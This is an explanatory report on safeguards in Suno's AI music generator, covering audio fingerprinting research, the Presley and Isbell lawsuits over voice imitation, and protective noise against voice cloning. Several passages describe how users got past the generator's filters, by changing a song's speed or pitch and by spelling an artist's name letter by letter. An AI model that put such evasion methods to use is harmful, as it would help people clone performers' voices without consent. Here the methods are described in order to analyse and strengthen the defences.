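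Suno declined to comment on The Verge's test but later described its safeguards in general terms. *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards* (Wieduwilt, 2026) reports that in June the company's chief product officer, Jack Brody, listed Audible Magic, Musixmatch and ACRCloud as companies that help screen content. Brody added that Suno did not use artist names as a category of training data and was building watermarking, fingerprinting and impersonation detection. He also argued that Suno offered more copyright protection than traditional music software ever had. That is a fair point about screening, since ordinary audio editors will open any song, but they don't generate a new performance in the singer's style.

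Shulman (2026) gave further details in August in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*. If a prompt names an artist, Suno replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics. Suno says it has never allowed prompts for specific artists, so this appears to explain an existing rule rather than respond to O'Brien. Shulman also promised limits on downloads and said Suno would adopt new watermarking and fingerprinting technology "in the coming weeks".

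A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that software can detect later. A streaming service could use it to identify a song as coming from Suno, and an output fingerprint could help the service find the song again. Neither would by itself show that the song imitated Beyoncé. Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* calls the details vague. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), published a month after Shulman's promise, does not mention watermarking, so Suno's use of it remains unconfirmed.

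From 3 September, Suno's download limits apply to all downloads, including those of older songs, according to its *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* reports that Pro subscribers get 20 downloads a month and Premier subscribers get 60. Suno explains in its *Upcoming Changes FAQ* that the limits are meant to make mass exports harder. Someone who wants to imitate one singer needs only one download, so the limits would not prevent this even if the Premier limit covers everything exported from Suno Studio.

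| Measure | Status in early October 2026 | Likely effect on an altered upload |
|---|---|---|
| Removing artist names from prompts | In force, according to Suno | None, because the upload needs no artist's name |
| Leaving artist names out of training data | In force, according to Suno | None on the filter, and an uncertain effect on the voice |
| Screening uploads and lyrics | In force | Direct, but large speed changes often got past it in O'Brien's test in April |
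| Download limits | In force since 3 September | Limits mass distribution but not the making of a cover |
| Watermarking and fingerprinting outputs | Promised in August, start unconfirmed | May help to trace a cover after export |
| Impersonation detection | In development in June | Depends on whether it checks singing voices |

Suno has also replaced the models that O'Brien tested, so his test no longer measures its current product. Axios reports that Suno launched version 6 on 9 September and planned to retire the earlier models. The new models still accept audio uploads, and a new generator does not fix a filter that runs before it. It could, however, change how closely a cover follows the recording and how well it preserves the singer's voice. O'Brien had already found a clear difference in the music between versions 4.5 and 5.

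The new training data might reduce the resemblance that comes from training. Brody told Axios that Suno had built version 6 from scratch with licensed music from Warner Music, data from its own users, and technical lessons from earlier models. But licensed recordings also contain famous voices, and the source of the rest of the training data is disputed. Sony Music and Universal Music allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train version 6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

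The most direct ways to catch altered uploads would be to improve the recogniser or to scan the audio again in the form the generator is about to use. A second scan would take more computing power and could falsely match more honest users' uploads, but it would address the mismatch that O'Brien exploited. It would not help the lesser-known musicians whose recordings passed unaltered, probably because they were not in the database.

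Suno could protect those musicians by extending the spoken-phrase check to any cover that keeps the uploaded singer's voice. The check would not need a database of songs, but it would block a songwriter who hired a singer for a demo, unless the singer were available to read the phrase. Suno could instead accept the upload but generate the cover in an unrelated voice, which would restrict most users less. It would then have to compare the finished vocal with the uploaded one, because a model that learned a famous voice in training might still reproduce it.

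## How audio fingerprints can recognise a recording whose pitch or speed has changed

Large speed changes often got famous songs past Suno's filter in The Verge's test, but an audio fingerprint can be designed to recognise a recording despite such changes. Engineers worked out how to do this more than twenty years ago. It depends on which measurements the fingerprint stores, because some change with the pitch or speed and others stay the same.

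### Shazam's method

The best-known fingerprint comes from Shazam, a service that names a song from a few seconds of sound recorded on a phone. Avery Wang described it in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* in 2003, when Shazam's database held about 1.8 million tracks.

The software first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each moment and each frequency. It keeps only the peaks, the points that are stronger than everything around them. Peaks are useful for recognising a recording because many survive background noise, compression and a poor microphone.

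A single peak could belong to almost any song, so the software pairs each one with several peaks that follow soon after. For every pair, it stores the two frequencies and the time between the peaks. If each of these numbers has 1,024 possible values, a pair has about a billion possible combinations, compared with about a thousand values for a single frequency. Pairing each peak with ten others takes about ten times as much storage, but Wang estimates that it makes searches about 10,000 times faster.

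To identify a clip, the software computes its pairs and looks each one up in the database. Some will match the wrong song by chance, so it also checks the timing. Suppose a pair occurs 3 seconds into the clip and 63 seconds into a song, a difference of 60 seconds. If the clip really comes from that song, many other pairs will have the same difference, whereas in a chance match the differences are scattered. The score is the number of pairs that agree, and the service chooses a threshold that keeps false matches below a set rate, such as 0.1%. The method tolerates heavy noise. Wang found that 1% to 2% of the pairs were enough to identify a badly corrupted 15-second clip.

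### What happens to a pair of peaks

Suppose a song has peaks at 1,000 Hz and 1,500 Hz, and the second comes 0.40 seconds after the first. When someone plays the song 1.25 times as fast, both frequencies rise by a factor of 1.25 and the gap shrinks by the same factor:

1,000 × 1.25 = 1,250 Hz

1,500 × 1.25 = 1,875 Hz

0.40 / 1.25 = 0.32 seconds

All three stored numbers have changed, so the lookup fails. Noise destroys only some pairs, but a change of speed alters every pair in the song. The timing check would fail too, because the clip gains a quarter of a second on the original every second.

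Two combinations of the numbers have not changed. The ratio of the frequencies is still 1.5, and the first frequency multiplied by the gap is still 400. In general, for a speed r, frequencies f₁ and f₂ and a gap g:

(r · f₂) / (r · f₁) = f₂ / f₁

(r · f₁) · (g / r) = f₁ · g

The r cancels in both cases. The table also includes changes in tempo alone and in pitch alone, each by the same factor.

| | Original | Faster playback | Tempo only | Pitch only |
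|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frequency | 1,000 Hz | 1,250 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 1,250 Hz |
| Second frequency | 1,500 Hz | 1,875 Hz | 1,500 Hz | 1,875 Hz |
| Gap | 0.40 s | 0.32 s | 0.32 s | 0.40 s |
| Frequency ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First frequency × gap | 400 | 400 | 320 | 500 |

The frequency ratio stays the same under all three changes in the table, but the product stays the same only under a plain change of playback speed. The software needs a third peak to get a measure of time that none of the changes affect. If that peak comes 1.00 second after the first, the two gaps have a ratio of 0.40/1.00 = 0.4. At 1.25 times the speed, the gaps shrink to 0.32 and 0.80 seconds, and their ratio is still 0.4.

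Wang and Culbert (2008) describe these constants in *Robust and Invariant Audio Pattern Matching*, a patent that dates back to a 2002 application. Their system uses the constants to find possible matches, then compares the numbers that did change. In the example, dividing the clip's frequency by the song's gives 1.25 for every true match, while chance matches give scattered values. A cluster at 1.25 therefore confirms the song and gives the clip's speed, to within 0.05% according to the patent. The software can then correct the clip's times and run the usual timing check.

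### Groups of three or four peaks

Six and Leman (2014) built *Panako*, an openly available system that fingerprints recordings using groups of three peaks. It measures frequency on a musical scale, where a change of pitch shifts every peak by the same number of semitones. For example, peaks at 1,000 and 1,500 Hz are about 7.02 semitones apart. Playing the song 1.25 times as fast raises both by 3.86 semitones, so the distance between them stays the same. Panako stores the distances between the three peaks and the ratio of their time gaps.

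These constants are less distinctive than the numbers they replace. A frequency ratio of 1.5 is a perfect fifth, one of the most common intervals in music, and it also occurs between the overtones of a single note. So Panako also records roughly where two of the peaks lie in the frequency range. This makes chance matches rarer, but it limits how far the pitch can move before the fingerprint changes.

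Six and Leman tested Panako on a database of 30,000 songs with clips of 20 to 60 seconds. The system made no false matches, but recognition fell steeply when the speed changed by more than about 8%. Rounding is one difficulty, because altering the audio can push a peak into the next cell of the spectrogram, and an exact lookup then misses it. *Panako 2.0* (Six, 2021) introduced a finer spectrogram and a search that accepts near-exact matches. Recognition of 20-second clips played 10% faster rose from 18% to 83%.

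*Quad-Based Audio Fingerprinting Robust to Time and Frequency Scaling* (Sonnleitner and Widmer, 2014) takes a different approach, borrowed from astronomy software that identifies which part of the sky a photograph shows without knowing the photograph's scale. Each fingerprint uses four peaks, called a quad. Two peaks mark opposite corners of a rectangle, and the software records the positions of the other two inside it as fractions of its width and height.

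To continue the example, let the peak at 1,000 Hz be one corner and a peak at 2,000 Hz, 1.00 second later, be the other. The peak at 1,500 Hz then lies 0.4 of the way across in time and 0.5 of the way up in frequency. At 1.25 times the speed, the corners are at 1,250 and 2,500 Hz and 0.80 seconds apart. The inner peak is now at 1,875 Hz after 0.32 seconds, and its position is:

0.32 / 0.80 = 0.4

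(1,875 − 1,250) / (2,500 − 1,250) = 0.5

The fourth peak adds two more numbers of the same kind. All four numbers stay the same when only the pitch or only the tempo changes, because the rectangle's width and height can stretch separately.

In 2016, Sonnleitner and Widmer tested a refined version in *Robust Quad-Based Audio Fingerprinting*, using a database of 100,000 songs. They altered clips by up to 30% in either direction, and the table shows how many the system identified correctly.

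| Length of clip | Playback speed changed | Tempo changed | Pitch changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 98.4% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 seconds | 94.8% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| 5 seconds | 77.0% | 70.9% | 56.3% |
| 2.5 seconds | 29.3% | 28.1% | 18.4% |

The rates are averages over 13 settings, one of which left the clip unaltered, so they slightly overstate how well the system recognises altered clips. The top row still shows that a fingerprint can recognise recordings despite large changes in a fairly large collection. A filter that receives whole songs has plenty of audio, but a voice-cloning service may receive only a few seconds, and at that length the method misses most altered clips.

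### Fingerprints learned from altered recordings

Newer systems train a neural network on altered copies of each recording to find the stable features, and the same kind of training can also help a voice check. The fingerprint is a list of numbers much like a speaker embedding, but it must differ between two recordings of the same person. For both recordings and voices, the training helps mainly with the kinds of alteration that the engineers included.

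In *PeakNetFP*, Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the peaks of music played at different tempos. It recognised more than 90% of 10-second clips at every tempo they tried, from half the original to double. Their reconstruction of the quad method recognised 3.6% at half tempo, a change far outside the 30% range of the earlier test. NeuralFP, a network a hundred times larger, did slightly better than PeakNetFP at the extreme tempos when they trained it on the same tempo changes. They did not test pitch changes.

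Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) studied both pitch and speed changes in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*. Most of them work for the company SoundPatrol. They took two networks already trained on large amounts of music, MuQ and MERT, and trained them further on altered copies. The copies' tempo ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 times the original, and their pitch was shifted by up to five semitones. They then used 10-second clips from 1,000 songs to search a database of 5,000 songs.

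| Fingerprint | Tempo changed | Pitch changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on MuQ | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Built on MERT | 100% | 92% | 81% |
| GraFPrint, an earlier neural system | 58% | 97% | 67% |
| NeuralFP | 39% | 91% | 55% |
| Dejavu, a program similar to Shazam | 25% | 91% | 12% |

NeuralFP scored 39%, but Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues got over 97% from the same design at tempos from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original. They had trained it specifically on tempo changes, which probably explains much of the gap. If so, training data can matter more than the design of the network.

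Dejavu's results are hard to believe. It recognised 91% of the pitch-shifted clips, even though a change of pitch alters both frequencies in a Shazam-style pair. It did much worse when only the tempo changed, which does not alter the frequencies. Singh and colleagues do not explain this. The five systems also scored nearly the same on pitch-shifted clips, so the pitch column is weaker evidence than the other two.

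Tests on speech show the effect of a pitch change more clearly. *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues, October 2026) compared three systems on recordings of 110 English speakers, with 1,100 recordings for each alteration. The systems were audfprint, another program that works like Shazam; GraFPrint; and PTC, a neural system that three of the researchers had designed.

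| Change of pitch | audfprint | GraFPrint | PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One semitone down | 0.0% | 97.3% | 52.8% |
| Half a semitone down | 0.1% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Half a semitone up | 0.1% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| One semitone up | 0.0% | 98.0% | 42.0% |

The percentages count individual fingerprints, and each recording has many, so PTC at 42% could still identify many of the recordings if its wrong answers were spread over different files. Audfprint had almost nothing left to match, as expected from the arithmetic for a pair of peaks.

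The ranking of the neural systems reversed when the tempo changed. PTC stayed close to 100% when speech was 15% faster or slower, while GraFPrint had its worst results in the study when speech was 15% faster. Altwlkany and colleagues recommend GraFPrint for most purposes and PTC where tempo changes are likely. A service that expects changes in both pitch and tempo might have to run two systems or train a new one.

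Not every neural fingerprint can reliably recognise a recording whose pitch has changed. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), another October benchmark, tested several systems on an index of 6,350 recordings. NMFP, a neural fingerprint for music, recognised 86.2% of altered clips overall, more than any other system. But when the pitch rose by two semitones, or about 12%, it recognised only 6%, and Chromaprint, an older design, recognised 1%. The exception was CLAP, a network that describes the general character of a sound instead of identifying a specific recording. It recognised 91% after the pitch change but only 17% of clips with moderate background noise, so it could not replace an ordinary fingerprint.

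Many developers are working on problems other than pitch and speed changes. *POLARIS* (2026), a fingerprint that appeared in September, deals only with distortions that leave pitch and tempo unchanged, such as noise and echo. *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions* (2026) proposes a much harder test, with pitch changes of up to an octave and speeds from half to double, in some cases combined with noise and room echo. Such combinations are more realistic than the single alterations used in most of the other studies.

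There is good evidence that a well-designed fingerprint can recognise songs after pitch or speed changes of 20% or 30%. The tests used collections of up to 100,000 songs, but a commercial catalogue may hold tens of millions.

### What the vendors claim

Audible Magic says its Broad Spectrum service can identify music with alterations far larger than those it sees in practice. It calls the approach innovative but does not explain it or publish its recognition rate, its false-match rate or the range of speeds it can handle. The research makes the claim plausible, but outsiders have no figures to check it against.

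Pex, a rival of Audible Magic, tracks music on social platforms. Mills (2023), in *The state of modified audio*, reports that 21.16% of the matches Pex found between July 2021 and March 2023 had an altered pitch or speed. Speed had changed in 20.10% of matches, pitch in 9.81% and both in 8.75%. By subtraction, 11.35% had only the speed changed and 1.06% had only the pitch changed. Audible Magic also finds that people change the pitch alone less often than the speed.

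Pex could count only the recordings it recognised, so the true share of altered music is higher if some alterations defeated its software. The share it found also varied widely between platforms, from about 18% on Facebook to almost 70% on Audiomack in early 2023, so Audible Magic's estimate of as much as half may be consistent with Pex's findings. Neither figure measures how often people alter songs before uploading them to a music generator.

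Pex says it can recognise songs at half to double speed and with the pitch up to an octave higher or lower. It also says it beat its competitors in private tests. These claims come from a page Mills wrote to sell the product, and the page gives no error rates for those tests.

### Larger searches and false matches

The crudest way to recognise an altered song is to replay the upload at many speeds and search for each version separately, so 13 speeds require 13 searches. Sonnleitner and Widmer consider this too slow for large collections. Their method avoids it but has to extract far more groups of peaks from the clip than from the songs in the database, because a change of tempo can move a peak out of the region where the software looks for peaks to group together. At about 1,500 groups per second of audio, a 20-second clip took 1.7 seconds to identify on average. Cutting this to 250 groups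 reduced the average to 0.74 seconds and lowered recognition only for the most severe changes.

Neural fingerprints take more storage and processing time. In the test on speech, GraFPrint needed 540 MB for the same recordings that audfprint stored in 3.6 MB. On the researchers' computer, it took about 130 milliseconds to process each second of audio, compared with 2.7 for audfprint. A company with a large catalogue would notice the difference, although it could use faster hardware.

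A larger database also makes false matches more likely, just as a longer list of protected voices does. Let F be the chance that one wrong song scores below the threshold. If the songs behave independently, the chance that all N wrong songs do so is:

F^N

Suppose each wrong song has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the threshold. An original upload then has about a 0.1% chance of a false match in a database of a million songs, and about a 9.5% chance in a database of 100 million.

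Sonnleitner and Widmer measured false matches by searching for songs that were not supposed to be in their database. Their system reported a match for 3.8% of one set of 18,229 songs and 2.7% of another set of 50,000. Some of these were probably duplicates with inconsistent labels, so the real error rate is probably lower. An upload filter with a 2.7% error rate would block 270 of every 10,000 original songs. Panako returned no false matches in its own test, which shows that a system can avoid most of them, but that version also missed many altered clips.

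### Original work that a filter blocks

The harm from a false match depends on what the service does with it. A royalty service can pay the wrong artist, and copyright enforcement can lead to a false accusation. A music generator may block a musician from using a song that nobody else has a claim to. None of these tests measures how often these harms occur, because they count the software's errors, not the decisions companies make afterwards.

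A filter can also block original work when the match is correct. When Shazam's users reported false matches, Wang often found that one song did contain a piece of the other. A fingerprint that still works when the speed changes will find more of these overlaps, such as a drum loop that two producers bought from the same library and used at different tempos. Better recognition could therefore increase wrongful blocks even if every match were correct.

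One remedy is to send doubtful matches to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them automatically. Methods based on constants help because they show how much the speed or pitch has changed. The reviewer could restore the upload to the original speed and listen to the two recordings side by side, but would still need proof that the uploader had the right to use the music.

### New recordings of the same voice

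Audio fingerprints identify specific recordings rather than the people heard in them. Wang's method could pick the right version of a song from several performances that people can hardly tell apart, but he did not expect it to recognise live performances of songs in the database. When a concert did match a studio recording, he thought lip-synching was the most likely explanation.

This precision helps find copies, but it leaves a gap in protection against voice cloning. If Beyoncé sings "Freedom" at a concert, the peaks differ slightly in time and frequency from those on the album, and no single change of speed will line them up. An interview has even less in common with the album. Reversing a change in pitch or speed does not help identify either recording, because neither is an altered copy of anything in the database.

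Version identification, the other task in the August 2026 benchmark, is recognising a song across different performances. It might identify the concert recording, but it would also match a stranger's cover of "Freedom", and it would miss the interview and a new song.

Learned fingerprints pick up some information about the voice. When Altwlkany and colleagues examined PTC's mistakes on speech with altered pitch, 29.7% of the wrong matches were other recordings of the same speaker. With 110 speakers, chance would give about 1%. But the remaining 70% were recordings of someone else, so the fingerprint is a poor substitute for a system that compares voices. Without such a comparison, someone who wants to clone a singer's voice can upload an unaltered recording that is missing from the database, and it will pass the fingerprint check.

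## The Elvis Presley case over voices that Suno produces from text

A generator that learned a singer's voice in training might reproduce it from a written request. Fingerprinting also can't catch this, because the user uploads no recording to check. On 6 November 2026, Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno in a federal court in California, claiming that its users can get his voice this way. The plaintiffs include Elvis Presley Enterprises and Raleigh Music Publishing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue Suno, testing the ELVIS Act*. The court has not ruled on any of their claims.

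### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs allege that on 7 October Suno produced two tracks called "He Is Still The King", each with a copy of Presley's voice, from a prompt that contained only lyrics. One line spelled out his name letter by letter, according to *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Fox Rothschild. Spelling the name this way is a perturbation, much like the respelled lyrics in The Verge's test.

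The plaintiffs attached 50 recordings of Suno's output to their original complaint. They raised the number to 164 in an amended complaint on 13 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elvis Estate Adds 114 AI Music Examples to Suno Lawsuit*. At least 42 of the new examples involve songs in the lawsuit. Another 72 are versions of other Presley songs. The plaintiffs seek no copyright damages for those songs, but offer the recordings to show that the copying was widespread and deliberate. One exhibit is allegedly a complete "Can't Help Falling in Love" with a synthetic Presley vocal.

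Like The Verge's covers, the 164 recordings are chosen examples, so they don't give a success rate. Not all of them show imitation from text alone. One track was labeled as made by a user from a saved voice called "Elvis". Suno's spoken-phrase check may have failed in that case, or the user may do a good Elvis impression. The two tracks from October are the clearest reported examples of imitation without an upload.

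Most of the money at stake depends on songs rather than the voice. The copyright claims cover 859 compositions, and the plaintiffs calculate the maximum for each claim from that number:

| Claim | Calculation | Amount sought |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the compositions | 859 × $150,000 | up to $128.85 million |
| Getting round technical protection | 859 × $2,500 | $2.15 million |
| Removing copyright information | 859 × $25,000 | $21.48 million |
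| Using Presley's voice and likeness | plaintiffs' estimate | over $50 million |

The plaintiffs demand just over $202 million in total, about a quarter of it for Presley's voice and likeness. They want the court to triple that part under a Tennessee provision that they say applies because Presley served in the US Army, which would bring the total to more than $302 million. The court might not let them collect all of these amounts together.

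They also want Suno to account for its training data and destroy unauthorised copies, including any in the model's weights, according to NetNewsLedger's *Elvis Rights Holders and Eminem Publisher Bring New Lawsuits Against Suno* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A voice is probably not stored in its own set of weights that Suno could delete, so such an order might force Suno to retrain the model.

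### How text could lead to a singer's voice

Even if Suno leaves artist names out of its training data, as it says, the model can still learn to associate a singer's voice with other words. Music models typically learn from recordings paired with descriptions or lyrics. If one singer made most of the recordings that fit a description, that description will tend to produce a voice like his.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model learns from a million recordings and that one singer made 600 of them. The description "1950s rockabilly, deep male voice" fits 400 of his recordings and 100 by everyone else. His share of the recordings with that description is:

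400 / (400 + 100) = 80%

Presley accounts for only 0.06% of the training data, but the description identifies him almost as well as his name would. A broad description such as "modern pop, female voice" might fit recordings by thousands of singers, none of whom would dominate. Removing names therefore gives the least protection to singers with a distinctive style and many recordings. A real model may also blend the voices it has learned, so the 80% is not a prediction of how often it would imitate Presley.

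The publisher Eight Mile Style makes a similar claim about Eminem in a separate suit, which it filed the same day over 269 compositions. It alleges that a list of style words that doesn't name Eminem can produce a track in the manner of his alter ego, Slim Shady. Eminem is not a party to the case.

Lyrics could have the same effect. The model may connect a famous line with the person who usually sings it, and it may have learned from tribute acts to connect songs about Presley with voices like his. In the October example, the line with the spelled-out name also mentioned rockabilly, so it is unclear whether the name, the style or the subject produced the voice. Testers could separate these explanations by keeping the lyrics the same and changing only the name.

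The Presley plaintiffs call a performer's name a "retrieval key" for what the model has stored about that performer. The same phrase appears in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed against Suno in August. They allege that entering only the name of the blues guitarist Buddy Guy produced a blues song with vocals like his. They also describe songs in a suitable style for several less famous musicians. Their claims do not depend on showing that Suno reproduced any specific recording.

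Later allegations in the same case give somewhat better evidence that Suno recognises names. MusicRadar's *Jason Isbell's Suno class action gathers pace* reports that the musicians say entering the name of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón without its accent produced trombone-led salsa, and that some of the lyrics included his name with the accent restored. If so, some part of the system evidently associated the unaccented name with him.

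That part may be separate from the one that generates the sound. If Suno replaces artists' names in prompts with musical descriptions, as it says, a language model could turn "Willie Colón" into a description of salsa and write his name correctly in the lyrics. The music model could then work from the description without having learned the name. This would explain the style of the songs. A specific enough description could also lead the music model to imitate the singer's voice, even though Suno's safeguard had removed his name from the prompt.

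### Suno's reply

Suno denies the allegations. Vice's *Elvis Presley Estate Warns 'The Next Elvis Won't Pick up a Guitar'* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Suno exists to help people make new, original music, "not to trade on anyone's name or likeness". The spokesperson said that the company prohibits unauthorised use of an artist's work and does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs. Outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics for misuse. Suno also said that it will keep strengthening its guardrails and adding safeguards for artists and users.

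In this reply, Suno describes its rules and checks but does not directly address whether its model can imitate Presley's voice. It came closer on 3 November, when it asked a Massachusetts court to dismiss the Isbell case and argued that its songs "do not replicate the auditory characteristics of any real artist's voice" closely enough for someone to mistake them for that artist's singing. The Presley plaintiffs call this "unequivocally false" and cite a listener's comment on one track: "I definitely thought Elvis was on this track." One comment is weak evidence of confusion. A blind listening test would be much stronger evidence, especially if it included recordings by Elvis impersonators.

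Checking the finished song would be more direct than blocking names in prompts. Suno's rival Udio (2024) told a court that it had released its product only after developing filters to block output that sounded too much like an existing artist's voice. But record labels that sued both companies that summer alleged that the systems could mimic singers such as Bruce Springsteen (Brittain, *Music labels' AI lawsuits create new copyright puzzle for US courts*). Udio gave no error rates for the filters in its statement.

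### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The voice claim relies mainly on Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024. It gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, according to Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds*. Tennessee passed an earlier law in 1984 partly to extend Presley's publicity rights beyond his death, as *Saving the Soul of Music City* explains. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns AI companies that rights in a dead person's voice may in some cases last forever.

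Under the ELVIS Act, a company can be liable for making someone's voice, or a recognisable simulation of it, available to the public when it knows that the use is unauthorised. A separate provision covers anyone who offers a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, if they know that the use is unauthorised.

The plaintiffs allege that Suno's primary purpose is to produce identifiable people's voices. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that people can use it to make songs in a voice nobody recognises. The provision fits a program sold for cloning one singer much better, and Fox Rothschild considers it an open question whether it covers a general music generator. The 164 recordings, if genuine, show that Suno can produce identifiable voices, but they are weak evidence that this is its main purpose.

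The provision on making a voice available looks more promising for the plaintiffs because it does not depend on the tool's main purpose. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that Suno knew of the unauthorised use. Suno could cite its safeguards as evidence that it tried to prevent imitation, but the plaintiffs could point to tracks that openly used Presley's name, such as "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock", which they say had more than 125,000 plays.

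Johnny Cash's estate brought an earlier case under the Act in November 2025, when it sued Coca-Cola over an advertisement in which a tribute singer sounded like Cash, according to American Songwriter's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Under New Tennessee Law*. The estate did not allege that Coca-Cola had used AI, so the case may help define what counts as a protected voice, but not which AI tools the Act covers.

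A ruling on AI voice clones under New York law is a closer comparison. Two voice actors alleged that Lovo had trained its generator on their recordings and sold clones of their voices under invented names. The court let their publicity claim proceed but dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Mondaq's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*. Lovo allegedly sold each voice as a separate product, whereas Suno says it forbids users from requesting specific artists. The ruling therefore supports the idea that a cloned voice can violate publicity rights, but it is less useful in the dispute over Suno's purpose.

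### Choice of law, free speech and copyright

The California court may first have to decide whether Tennessee law applies, since Suno is based in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs argue that it does because Presley's home was in Tennessee when he died in 1977 and the state has the strongest interest in the outcome. Suno could argue that the law of the place where it designed and ran the service should govern. But in the Isbell case it has objected to musicians using the laws of states where none of them lived, and that reasoning would favour Tennessee law for Presley. The choice matters because states differ on whether, and for how long, publicity rights survive a person's death.

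Suno has already made a free-speech argument in the Isbell case. It says that its users often use an artist's name as shorthand for a genre, much as a producer might ask musicians for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". It also argues that copyright law does not protect artistic style (Adlin, 2026, *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles*). This defense is strong against a complaint about rockabilly guitar or a Memphis sound. It is less convincing if a listener cannot distinguish the vocal from Presley's own, which is why the plaintiffs insist that they are suing over his voice and not his "vibe".

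The ELVIS Act exempts comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but only as far as the First Amendment protects them. A court might therefore excuse a song that uses Presley's voice to mock his fans, but not an unauthorised "new Elvis single". The exemption could protect some tracks made with Suno without protecting the service as a whole.

Copyright pre-emption is the rule that federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims. Suno could use it because the plaintiffs rely on many of the same tracks for their state and copyright claims. Suno has raised pre-emption against a claim under Tennessee law before, in a case about downloading and copying musicians' songs. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the state claim and allowed the disputed federal claims to proceed. But the musicians had not contested Suno's pre-emption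 argument, and their state claim was under a consumer-protection law, not the ELVIS Act.

The plaintiffs can answer that a voice is not a copyrighted work and that the right to it belongs to the performer or the performer's heirs, regardless of who owns the songs. This answer is weakest for the copy of "Can't Help Falling in Love", where the alleged wrong includes copying a composition, and stronger for "He Is Still The King", if the lyrics and melody are new and only the voice is Presley's. Suno's licences may also give it limited protection, because permission to train on a record label's songs does not necessarily include permission to imitate the singers.

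Suno had not formally answered the original complaint in the Presley case by 9 November, and the amended complaint of 13 November is the latest reported filing. In late November, another 16 artists, including The Chicks, joined the Isbell case, and some of them allege that Suno's new version 6 still responds to their names. The added plaintiffs live in ten more states, which largely removes Suno's objection about residence but does not affect its argument about style.

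### The federal NO FAKES Act

A federal bill would reduce the dependence on state law. Members of Congress introduced the NO FAKES Act in both chambers on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. The bill would give everyone a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and would cover people who have died. It has exceptions for uses such as news and parody, and a procedure for removing unauthorised copies from online platforms. It is not yet law; the latest reported step is the committee vote, which sent it to the full Senate.

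## Protective noise that makes a recording hard to clone

In the earlier cases, users altered requests or recordings to get past a check, but singers and speakers can also alter their own recordings before publishing them, to protect their voices. Protective noise is a faint change that listeners should barely notice, but cloning models are sensitive to small changes, so it makes them copy the voice badly. It doesn't depend on any company's safeguards, so it could work even against open models that people run on their own computers.

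### How faint noise can have a large effect

A cloning model works out what a voice sounds like from a great many numbers, since one second of digital speech often contains 16,000 values. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model adds up all 16,000 to get one number in a speaker embedding, giving each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 0.001 mostly cancels out, and it typically shifts the total by only about 0.0013 (0.01 × 0.001 × √16,000). If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up:

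16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.16

The second noise is no stronger than the first, but its effect is more than 120 times as large. Although real networks are more complicated, software can still calculate whether to raise or lower each value.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, express the protector's aim in symbols. Let x be the original recording, δ the noise and M the cloning model. H is the speaker's identity as a listener perceives it, and SV is the result of an automatic speaker check. The protector wants a δ below a set size for which:

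H(x + δ) ≈ H(x)

H(M(x + δ)) ≠ H(x) and SV(M(x + δ)) ≠ SV(x)

In words, the protected recording still sounds like the speaker, but a clone made from it convinces neither people nor software. To find such noise, a program needs a score to improve. A simple one is:

D(M(x + δ), x) − λ · P(x + δ, x)

D measures how far the cloned voice is from the speaker's, and P measures how much the noise changes the sound of the recording. The constant λ sets the penalty for audible changes. The program starts with some noise, calculates which small adjustment would raise the score, makes it and repeats. Other tools avoid a new search for every recording by training a network in advance to produce the noise, as *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) explains.

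### My Music My Choice

Binghamton University and the startup Cauth AI developed My Music My Choice, a tool for singers. A musician would apply it to the vocal before mixing and releasing the song. ScienceBlog's *A New Tool Hides Singers' Voices from the AI Systems* describes a neural network that alters the vocal. Its designers balanced four goals. The altered vocal should stay close to the original and sound the same to listeners, while any clone made from it should differ greatly from the original and be unintelligible.

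*My Music My Choice* tests its protective noise on 150 songs. The main measure is STOI, which estimates how intelligible a recording is, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing it with a reference. ScienceBlog's STOI figures differ from those in the paper's abstract, though both show a large drop.

| Measure | Protected vocal | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| STOI, according to the abstract | 0.944 | 0.558 |
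| STOI, according to ScienceBlog | 0.912 | 0.420 |
| Perceptual quality, out of 4.5 | 3.87 | just over 1.0 |
| Subjective quality, out of 5 | 3.88 | just above 2 |

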